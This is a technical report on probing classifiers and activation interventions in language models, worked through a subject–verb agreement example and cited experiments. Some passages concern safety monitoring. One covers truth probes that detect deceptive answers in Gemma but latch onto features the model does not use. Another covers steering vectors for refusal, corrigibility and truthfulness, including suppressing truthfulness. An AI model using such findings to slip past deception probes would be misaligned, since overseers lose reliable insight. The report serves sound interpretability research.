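# Probing classifiers at intervention sites, and whether their gradients should train the intervention

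## Activations, probes and interventions

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. An intervention changes those numbers partway through the computation so that researchers can see how this affects the output. Both are standard tools of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A probe shows that information about a concept is available at some point inside the network, and an intervention there tests whether the output depends on that information.

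Researchers train some interventions by adjusting their parameters with gradient descent. If a probe sits where the intervention acts, they can choose whether to train the intervention to reduce the probe's error as well. Understanding the consequences of this choice requires a few definitions, which a single pair of sentences can illustrate.

### Activations and intervention sites

Most of the relevant work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the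 last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ for a given input. We write it as $h_{\ell,t} \in \mathbb{R}^d$, or $h$ when the layer and position are clear. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) takes its running example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with $d = 896$.

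Now the sentences. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of interpretability methods on grammatical tasks, use pairs like this one:

- The author near the senators ⇒ is
- The authors near the senators ⇒ are

The arrow points to the verb that a competent speaker expects next. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, here "author" or "authors", not with the nearest noun. In the singular sentence, "senators" does not match the verb in number. *Under the Hood* (2018) calls such a noun an attractor, and it makes the task harder for a model that copies the number of the nearest noun.

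The singular sentence is the base input $x_b$ and the plural one is the source input $x_s$. Their activations at matching places are $h_b$ and $h_s$. The difference $z = \log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is})$ summarizes the output. If the model has learned the grammar, $z$ is negative on the base and positive on the source.

The two sentences differ only in the word "author(s)", and the network must carry that difference from there to the prediction. The activations at "The" are the same in both runs, because each position in these models draws only on itself and earlier positions. From the subject noun onwards, the activations can differ. At the last layer, only the final position ("senators") affects the next token, so the difference must have reached that position by then. Which layers and positions carry it in between has to be found by experiment. An intervention site is the layer and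 position, or the set of them, at which an experimenter changes the activation.

### Probes

To build a probe for number, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, saves the activation at one site for each, and labels it singular or plural. The network itself stays fixed. The researcher then fits a classifier to the saved vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear version its usual form:

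$$q_\theta(c \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_c$$

Here $c$ is a class, and $\theta = (W, b)$ are the probe's parameters, with one row of $W$ and one entry of $b$ per class. With two classes, only the difference between the rows matters, so the probe reduces to one weight vector $w$ and a threshold. It measures how far the activation lies along $w$ and compares the result with the threshold.

Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss over the labelled examples. The loss on an example $(h_i, c_i)$ is $-\log q_\theta(c_i \mid h_i)$. It is near zero when the probe gives the correct class a probability near 1, is about 0.69 when that probability is one half, and grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. For a linear probe the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

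Some probes are nonlinear. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models gives the simplest case, with one hidden layer:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Such a probe can pick up a concept that no single direction in the activation separates. It is still small, in the sense that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, have in mind when they call a probe "a small model trained on the internal hidden states" of another: the network has already computed the activations, so running the probe is the only extra cost. Some arithmetic gives the scale. On a 896-number activation, a two-class linear probe has 897 parameters, and a probe with 64 hidden units has about 57,000, next to roughly half a billion in the network. No agreed threshold marks where "small" ends. Size matters for more than cost,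 though, because a large enough probe may work the concept out for itself instead of finding it in the activation.

### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention adds a fixed vector. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a study of how to construct such vectors, the additive edit is

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers call this activation steering when the purpose is to change behaviour. The edit takes no notice of what the activation already contains: a plural sentence gets the same push towards "plural" as a singular one.

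A subspace edit overwrites instead of adding. Choose $r$ perpendicular directions of unit length and stack them as the rows of a matrix $R$. Then $Rh$ lists the coordinates of $h$ along those directions, and

$$\tilde h = h + R^\top(s - Rh)$$

replaces these coordinates with target values $s$ while everything perpendicular to them stays as it was. The targets can come from anywhere. Setting $s = 0$ erases whatever the subspace held. *ReFT* (2024), a method for adapting language models to new tasks, computes the targets from the activation itself as $s = Wh + b$, with $R$, $W$ and $b$ all learned.

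An interchange intervention takes its target values from a second run of the same network. The experimenter runs the source sentence, records its activation, and then runs the base sentence with part or all of the activation at the site replaced by the recorded one. For a subspace, $s = Rh_s$, and the edit becomes

$$\tilde h = h_b + R^\top(Rh_s - Rh_b).$$

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe the same operation as rotating both activations into new axes, swapping the chosen coordinates, and rotating back. With a single unit direction $v$, this reduces to $\tilde h = h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$, the form that Arora and colleagues use throughout their benchmark. A two-class linear probe also has a single direction, given by its weight vector, so they can scale that vector to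 unit length and use it as $v$.

As a made-up example with $d = 2$, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h_b = (2, 1)$ and $h_s = (6, 3)$. The base has coordinate 2 along $v$ and the source has 6, so the interchange adds $4v$ and yields $(4.4, 4.2)$. This vector matches the source along $v$ and the base along the perpendicular direction. An additive edit with $\alpha = 4$ gives the same vector for this pair, but the two methods give different results on a sentence that already has coordinate 6. The additive edit raises the coordinate to 10, perhaps higher than in any natural sentence, whereas an interchange with another plural source leaves it roughly unchanged.

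If $R$ covers all $d$ dimensions, the formula reduces to $\tilde h = h_s$. This is whole-state patching, in which the experimenter copies the entire activation at the site from source to base. Tanyel and Ayvaz stress that it learns nothing. It has no parameters to fit, so it transfers only what the network computed at the site. But it transfers all of that, including any difference between the two inputs that is unrelated to number. The sentences in a pair should therefore differ in the concept under study and in as little else as possible.

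### Where the probe's gradient goes

The gradient of a quantity with respect to a vector lists how fast the quantity changes as each entry of the vector changes. If $L$ is a loss and $\delta$ is a small change to a vector $h$, then $L(h + \delta) \approx L(h) + \nabla_h L \cdot \delta$. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and gradient descent repeats such steps. If a parameter affects the loss only through an activation, the chain rule gives the parameter's gradient by multiplying the derivatives along the path. A program can apply this rule backwards from the loss through any number of layers without changing them, so an intervention in the middle of a network can be trained while the network's own weights stay fixed.

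With a probe added, this set-up has three sets of parameters: the network's weights, the probe's parameters $\theta$, and the intervention's parameters $\phi$, such as the direction $v$ or the matrix $R$. The probe is trained using the gradient of its error with respect to $\theta$. The same error also has a gradient with respect to the activation that the probe reads and, if the intervention produced that activation, with respect to $\phi$. The question in this report is whether to use the gradient with respect to $\phi$ to train the intervention.

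A researcher can stop the probe's gradient from reaching the intervention. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it, and pointed to a software operation that passes the activation forward to the probe unchanged and sends no gradient back. They wanted to protect a network that was still in training. Here the network is fixed, so the operation protects the intervention instead. The probe reads the edited activation, and the intervention trains exactly as it would without a probe.

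Without the cut, the probe's error flows back into $\phi$. Take an interchange intervention on the sentence pair, with $\tilde h_\phi$ for the edited activation, $y_s$ for the verb that the source sentence calls for ("are") and $c_s$ for the source's number (plural). The output loss is

$$L_{\text{out}}(\phi) = -\log p(y_s \mid x_b,\; h_b \leftarrow \tilde h_\phi),$$

where the arrow means that the network runs on the base sentence with the edited activation put in place of its own. Trained on this term alone, the matrix $R$ is what distributed alignment search, the method of Geiger and colleagues, would learn for this task. The probe loss is

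$$L_{\text{probe}}(\phi) = -\log q_\theta(c_s \mid \tilde h_\phi),$$

and in the plainest version $\theta$ stays fixed while $\phi$ trains. The combined objective adds the two:

$$L(\phi) = L_{\text{out}}(\phi) + \lambda\, L_{\text{probe}}(\phi).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the probe term contributes to the loss. At $\lambda = 0$, the probe again only measures and does not train the intervention. Whole-state patching has no parameters $\phi$, so neither loss term has anything to train. The probe could also be placed elsewhere, such as at a later layer, but the intervention site is the natural place to start.

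The output loss depends on every layer after the intervention site, so it falls only if those layers respond to the edit. The probe loss is computed from the activations at the site, so an edit along the probe's weight vector lowers it whether or not any later layer uses that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz make a related distinction when they classify methods by objective, with a probe fitted to the network's states and distributed alignment search fitted to the effect of its own intervention. The combined objective includes both kinds of fit.

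Suppose that at some stage of training the edited run gives "are" a probability of 0.99, while the probe gives plural a probability of only 0.5 on the edited activation. Training is almost finished if the output loss is the only objective. Under the combined objective with $\lambda = 1$, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the probe, so $R$ will keep changing until the probe also gives plural a high probability. That extra change can be described as a correction, because a competent probe should classify an activation that really carries "plural" as plural, or equally as a distortion, because the later layers were already responding correctly and the probe doesn't take into account how they work.

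### Explanation and control

Which description is right depends partly on the intervention's purpose. Geiger and colleagues want to explain the network, so they ask whether a simple, readable algorithm ("store the subject's number, then choose the verb that matches") faithfully describes what it does. An interchange intervention tests one part of that claim. If the subspace $R$ holds the subject's number, swapping its contents should affect the output as swapping the number would in the algorithm. For this purpose, an edit's effect can be too large as well as too small. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a learned effect inflated when it exceeds the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, because the excess needs an explanation other than "the network stores the concept here".

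*ReFT* starts from the same formula but has a different purpose, which is to control the model's behaviour. It keeps the subspace edit but drops the source run, and instead learns target values that make the model do well on a task. The network doesn't have to be able to compute those values on its own, because only the resulting behaviour matters. A strong effect is therefore welcome as long as it does no damage elsewhere.

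The two aims are easy to confuse because the same observation, that editing an activation changed the answer, is used to support both. Two papers address the difference directly. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) asks whether a successful edit at some location is evidence that the network computes the behaviour there, and trains the best edit it can find at a given location. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) starts from an additive vector that changes an answer and asks what one can conclude about the model's own computation. One of its checks compares the vector with the activation the model produces on a suitable prompt. Control doesn't require answering either question, because its goal is only to change the answer.

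Adding the second term of the combined objective, $\lambda L_{\text{probe}}$, might make the learned intervention describe more accurately what the network does, or make it more effective at changing what the network does. It could do either without the other, or neither. A probe loss might hold $R$ to directions that natural sentences actually use, which would improve the description but weaken the effect on the verb. It might also make the edit work more reliably on new sentences while $R$ still points at something the network never uses to choose between "is" and "are" when there is no intervention.

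## What a probe's accuracy shows and what it leaves open

Suppose that a linear probe for grammatical number, trained on a middle layer's activations at subject nouns such as "senators", classifies 97% of new sentences correctly. This shows that the subject's number can usually be predicted from those activations, but not that the network stores number there and uses it to choose between "is" and "are". The probe may be relying on traces of the individual words, which the activations also contain. Or the activations may represent number, but the later layers may get it from somewhere else. A probe loss pushes an intervention towards whatever the probe responds to, so its value as a training signal depends on how often either problem occurs.

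Belinkov's (2021) survey *Probing Classifiers* traces the difficulty to how researchers build probes. They train the network on its own task, then fit the probe to its activations without further reference to that task. The probe's score measures a correlation between activations and concept, and deleting every layer after the site would not change it. According to Belinkov, early work largely assumed that the network used what the probe found. He also describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy that casts doubt on this assumption. They built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so a model trained on the data had no use for the property. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

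### How much of the score belongs to the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's score could be achieved without any linguistic information. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags (singular noun, plural noun, past-tense verb and so on), using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers. Their control task keeps the sentences and the 45 tags but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. "Cat", for example, might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags with the frequencies they have in real text, so lucky guesses are about as common as in the real task. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right, apart from lucky guesses, only by recognising the word and remembering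 its tag, which works only for words that occurred in training.

The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was then the usual way to keep probes simple, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

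The larger probe also often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, and combined them itself. Their comparison of probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their material, fits such a probe better than Alain and Bengio's comparison to a thermometer.

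Selectivity can change the choice of site as well. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use its identity to make predictions. On an untrained recurrent network over the same word vectors, the probe reached 96.3%, almost the same accuracy as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. A researcher who places an intervention where probe accuracy peaks may therefore be placing it where words are easiest to recognise.

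*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the random task doesn't look like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, and the best possible solution is a pure lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. The paper instead proposes comparing how much information about a property an activation holds before and after applying a fixed function to it. Belinkov reports that later work found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity, both in theory and in practice.

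*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method built on prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a random-tag control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that random labels cannot be in the representation, so the probe must have learned them itself. But an activation does hold the word's identity, and a random tag is a function of that identity. High control accuracy can therefore come from a representation in which words are easy to recognise as well as from a probe with a large capacity to memorise. Selectivity remains useful for comparing probes on the same activations, as with the two ELMo probes, but is less useful for judging one probe on its own.

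Belinkov points out that the original recipe suits properties of words, but that it is less clear what to randomise for other properties. One option is to identify the shortcut a probe is most likely to use and build the control around it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) do this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They let a language model write out its reasoning, copied the activation at each generated token into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activation. The likely shortcut was position, because copying activations from early in the chain produces correct answers more often. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations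 at the same position.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Position alone raises a probe's AUROC only slightly above chance here.

### Tokens that matter and tokens that a probe can read

Good controls make it more credible that the activation itself holds the concept, but they can't show what the later layers do with it. Finding that out requires an intervention. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used both probes and interventions on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network uses it to make the final classification.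 Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count from 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles in synthetic images. The objects lined up with the patch grid, so each object's tokens were easy to identify. The model counted perfectly on both training and test images.

Their basic pair is an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B removed. They patched one object or the CLS token at a time, copying its whole activation at a given layer from one run to the other. When they copied B's activation into the place where B had been, the count changed from 1 to 2, but only when they patched early layers. One would expect this from a network that starts with local information.

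Patching object A's token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2 when the activation came from the two-object image, and from 2 to 1 in the other direction. This was surprising because A is present in both images. By those layers, A's token had evidently picked up something about the rest of the scene. Patching CLS changed the answer only in the final layers.

The linear probes for the count showed almost the opposite pattern. On object tokens, they were imprecise in the middle layers, where patching worked, and exceeded 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where patching no longer worked. On CLS, they exceeded 90% in the middle layers, well before patching CLS had any effect.

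The architecture partly explains this, because patch tokens can no longer influence CLS after the last attention step, so whatever a probe finds in an object token at that point cannot affect the answer. For CLS in the middle layers, Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information from the patch tokens into CLS, and that this later input outweighs the patched value. An edit at either site could reduce a probe's error to zero without changing the count.

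The opposite mismatch, in which a token matters although the probe does poorly on it, is harder to interpret. In one test, the source image had three objects and the base image had only a rectangle. Patching the rectangle's token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the token may hold something vaguer than a count, perhaps that there are more objects elsewhere. A ten-way probe for the exact number would do badly on that signal, while a probe for "more than one object" might do well. The probes also had only about 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers each. "Weakly decodable" here means that a linear probe trained to predict the exact count from this much data did not do well. Huang and Chang checked the patching pattern on 20 image pairs, all with one trained model.

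### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

The counting experiments compare whole tokens. A probe's direction at a single site can also be a mixture, with some parts that the network uses and others that it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took one apart with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, only a few of them active at a time. Feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that varies with the input. The score of a linear probe with weights $w$ then splits into one contribution per feature:

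$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

The probe detects whether a statement is true. Tiwari and colleagues applied it at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model prompted to answer factual questions deceptively, and it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

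They then removed features from the activation by subtracting $f_i d_i$ and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13.0% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 26.9%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. But the probe's score shifted more when the probe-only features were removed (a relative shift of 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05). The model still gave valid True/False answers throughout, so the flips weren't caused by the model breaking down.

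The order was the same across five resamples of the data (10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%). It was also the same when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other, although the gap between shared features (12.2%) and probe-only features (8.5%) was smaller.

Output sensitivity was one of the criteria for choosing the shared features, which may have given them an advantage, but it can't explain the result by itself. Removing the 16 features chosen by sensitivity alone flipped only 5.4% of answers. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a feature is a larger one. A feature can also have a large gradient but almost never be active.

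The experiments also showed that the probe had found something the model uses, since removing the probe's whole direction from the activation flipped 18.1% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how strongly each feature fires as well as how well it aligns with the probe's direction, removing them flipped 17.6%. That selection used no information about the model's output and shared only three features with the 16 best-aligned ones. Judging importance by the weights alone failed because a large weight on a feature that fires rarely or weakly contributes little to the probe's predictions on real inputs.

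All of these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. Removing the shared features took away a bias towards answering "True" but did not make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Tiwari and colleagues describe a further problem when explaining why they left out a second kind of truth probe. They fitted this probe by logistic regression with several strengths of penalty on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features with the largest weights changed. They compared the top 30 features with no penalty to the top 30 at each penalty strength. The overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) was 0.62 for the weakest penalty and 0.07 for the strongest.

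### How a regression probe can point at noise

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) work out exactly how a penalty changes the weights of a regression probe, which predicts a number instead of a class. These weights matter for training interventions because the gradient of a linear regression probe's error with respect to the activation is always a multiple of its weight vector, so if the weights point in a useless direction, the gradient does too.

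Take $n$ activations $h_j$ with target values $f_j$, such as people's birth years, and subtract the averages from both. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the coordinates of the activations are uncorrelated. For one such direction $v$, write $z_j = v^\top h_j$ for the coordinate, and

$$\sigma_v^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j^2, \qquad c_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j f_j$$

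for its variance and its covariance with the target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared error has no terms that mix the weights of two directions, and the probe can choose each weight separately. With a penalty $\rho$ on the squared weight (ridge regression), it minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \rho w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j z_j(w z_j - f_j) + \rho w = 0$, and dividing by $n$ and solving for $w$ yields

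$$w = \frac{c_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \rho/n}.$$

Ordinary least squares is the case $\rho = 0$, in which the weight is covariance divided by variance. Even a direction unrelated to the target will usually have some covariance with it in a finite sample. This covariance has a typical size of $\sigma_v \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target, so without a penalty the weight is about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$. The weight is therefore larger for directions along which the activations vary less.

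For example, let $n = 8000$ and let the target have variance 1. A direction that the network uses, with variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, gets a weight of 0.25. An unrelated direction with variance 0.000001 has a chance covariance of about 0.000011 with the target, and dividing that covariance by the variance gives a weight of about 11. With $\rho/n = 0.01$, the unrelated direction's weight drops to about 0.001, while the weight of the direction the network uses drops only to 0.249.

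The penalty hardly changes the probe's predictions. The coordinate along the unrelated direction is typically about 0.001, so even with a weight of 11 it contributes about 0.01 to a prediction, against about 0.5 from the useful direction. The penalty matters much more for an intervention. If these were the only two directions, the weight vector without a penalty would lie almost 89° away from the useful direction, and an interchange along that vector would transfer about 0.05% of the difference between source and base in the coordinate that the network uses. With the penalty, the interchange would transfer nearly all of the difference.

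Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a small transformer trained on Mess3, an artificial process that emits symbols according to three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and these probabilities are the probe's target. Because the correct output can be computed for any such set of probabilities, one can check precisely whether an edit had the right effect. The second network is Llama-2-7B, prompted with "{name} was born in 19" for 8,000 people. The probe predicts the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name, and an interchange along the probe's direction should move the predicted decade from the base person's to the source person's.

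In the table, intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after the edit and the output the edit should have produced, in decades squared for Llama. The penalised probe is the one that did best on this measure. The reference is DAS, which trains its directions directly on the effect of the interchange.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
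|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Probe, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Probe, penalty 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe, penalty 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On both networks, the probe with the lowest error gives the worst direction for intervening. For Llama, intervening along that direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The DAS direction for Llama moves the answer best, but a linear readout along it leaves 69% of the variance in birth year unexplained. Even the good directions give only partial control, since a loss of 7.07 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.7 decades.

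Testing a probe on new data is the usual protection against fitting noise, and it works for Llama. The unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on held-out data, while the penalised probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The test doesn't reveal the problem for Mess3, where the unpenalised probe still had less than a tenth of the penalised probe's error on unseen sequences, but editing along its directions still had virtually no effect. Sampling noise can't explain the main Mess3 results, because Emneby and colleagues fitted those probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Even so, some directions with almost no variance have a small covariance with the target, and dividing by the variance inflates it just as it would inflate noise. They don't establish where that covariance comes from.

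They also checked whether directions that looked useless individually might work in combination. For Llama, they used DAS to search among all combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, and found none with a real effect. The penalty also doesn't simply favour the directions that vary most. Llama's largest principal component has a variance of 25,570, thousands of times that of the best penalised direction, yet the penalised probe gives it little weight.

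The derivation shows why an unpenalised regression probe can go wrong, but it does not guarantee that adding a penalty fixes the problem. That claim needs more caution because it rests on the two experiments, only one of which uses a language model. The theory also covers only regression, whereas most probes, including the number probe for "author" and "authors", are classifiers. The logistic truth probes of Tiwari and colleagues show that the penalty can matter a great deal for classifiers too, but they do not show which penalty finds the features that the model uses.

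Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by its intervention loss. As the penalty grows, probe loss only rises, while intervention loss falls and then rises, so finding the best penalty requires running the interventions. Each candidate probe was still trained only for decodability, yet one of about a dozen landed within 30° of the DAS direction. However, a probe selected this way is no longer independent evidence about an intervention, because intervention results helped choose it.

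### Directions that steer backwards

Even without sampling noise, a probe's weights can differ from the concept's direction. Suppose one coordinate of the activation holds the concept plus some unrelated fluctuation, and another holds the fluctuation alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$, although the concept is only in the first. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite classifiers' tendency to cancel noise as their reason for starting from class averages instead of steering along probe weights.

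The simplest direction of that kind runs from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. A ridge probe for a yes-or-no concept approaches this direction under a very heavy penalty, because its weights become proportional to the covariances. Computing the direction doesn't require dividing by tiny variances or canceling noise, so one might hope that adding it to an activation would at least push the output the right way.

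Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that it sometimes does the reverse. They computed these difference vectors for individual attention heads (the parts of a transformer layer that move information between positions) in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The concepts were truthfulness, refusal, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They kept only heads whose vector separated examples with and without the concept at an AUROC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness). Then they added each vector at more than 40 positive and negative strengths and measured how strongly the model's multiple-choice answers expressed the concept.

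Every combination of model and concept had steering vectors with the opposite of their intended effect. The study collected the three strongest from each, 45 in all, along with 45 that worked as intended. One of the inverted vectors, for wealth-seeking in Qwen, had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the answers less wealth-seeking. Earlier work had found that a steering vector can backfire on a minority of inputs, mostly when it separates the concept poorly, but these vectors separate it well and reverse the average effect.

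Torop and colleagues then looked at later attention heads that also separate the concept. Adding a normal vector moved the activations in those heads towards "concept present", whereas adding an inverted one moved them towards "concept absent". The average size and sign of this shift distinguished normal from inverted vectors with an AUROC of 0.91, and the sign alone classified 81% of the 90 vectors correctly. The shift can be measured before the model generates any text. Torop and colleagues regard it as a symptom, not an explanation. A head that detects a concept and then dampens it would behave this way, but their experiments don't test for that.

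Detecting that a head's vector pushes later heads the wrong way is enough to correct it. Inference Time Intervention, an established steering method, selects the heads that best separate a concept and adds all their vectors with the same sign. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for each head whose vector pushed later heads the wrong way. This improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered three models, five concepts, and both promotion and suppression. The improved experiments included all 20 on Gemma and Olmo and 7 of the 10 on Qwen, with gains from 0.9% to 138%. When the aim was to suppress truthfulness in Gemma, the original method raised the truthfulness score from 0.71 without steering to 0.75, while the corrected version lowered it to 0.65.

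At an inverted head, the probe loss would favor the wrong edit. Moving the activation along the difference vector makes the concept easier to detect there, which lowers the probe loss, but it also moves the output away from the concept, which raises the output loss. It is hard to judge from these experiments how often this would happen in practice, because Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest cases. Their results establish that inverted vectors exist in all three models, but not what share of accurate directions are inverted.

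## Editing activations with a trained probe

A probe's weights can point in a direction that the network ignores. To test for this, one can edit an activation until the probe changes its answer, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the verb changes too. Interpretability researchers call this causal probing. The edits in this section are computed only from an already trained probe, without using the network's output, so they may not change that output.

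### The gradient edit, step by step

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) describes a general version for any differentiable probe. Suppose the aim is to make the network treat the subject of "The author near the senators" as plural, and the site is the phrase's last position in some middle layer.

The experimenter first trains a probe for number on activations from many sentences, then freezes its parameters $\theta$. Until now the activations were fixed and the probe changed. From here on the probe is fixed and the activation changes. With plural as the target value, the loss to reduce is

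$$L(h) = -\log q_\theta(\text{plural} \mid h).$$

If the probe is linear and assigns probability $p$ to plural, the gradient is $\nabla_h L = -(1-p)\,w$, where $w$ is the weight vector pointing towards plural. A step against the gradient adds a multiple of $w$, so the activations for every sentence move in the same direction. With a nonlinear probe, the gradient's direction depends on the activation, so the direction of the edit varies between sentences.

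The edit needs a size limit because this loss has no minimum for a linear probe: the further the activation moves along $w$, the closer $p$ comes to 1. Far from the activations used in training, though, the probe's predictions mean little. The usual limit $\epsilon$ caps the change in any single entry of the activation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses up the whole allowance in one step:

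$$\tilde h = h - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_h L(h)),$$

where the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into $+1$ or $-1$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any entry that has gone past the limit.

The experimenter then replaces $h$ with $\tilde h$, runs the remaining layers as usual, and records the output. If the edit worked, "are" is now more probable than "is".

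Because FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, it shifts every entry by the same amount, however little the probe depends on it. With a limit of 0.112, an activation with 768 entries moves a distance of $0.112 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 3.1$. If a linear probe's weights $w$ are roughly normally distributed, the direction of that move is about 37° from $w$.

Both methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier. Davies and colleagues adapted them from an experiment by Kos, Fischer and Song on a network that encodes and reconstructs images. Kos and colleagues changed an image's encoding until a classifier assigned it to another class, and the reconstructed image then resembled that class. In a language model, the layers before the site act as the encoder and the layers after it as the decoder. Because the methods were designed to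 fool classifiers, an edit might fool the probe without having the intended effect on the model's output.

A gradient edit needs no source sentence, which helps when no well-matched pair exists. But following a probe's gradient can produce values that no sentence would produce, whereas an interchange intervention copies coordinates that the model computed on a real sentence.

### Agreement, syntax and Othello

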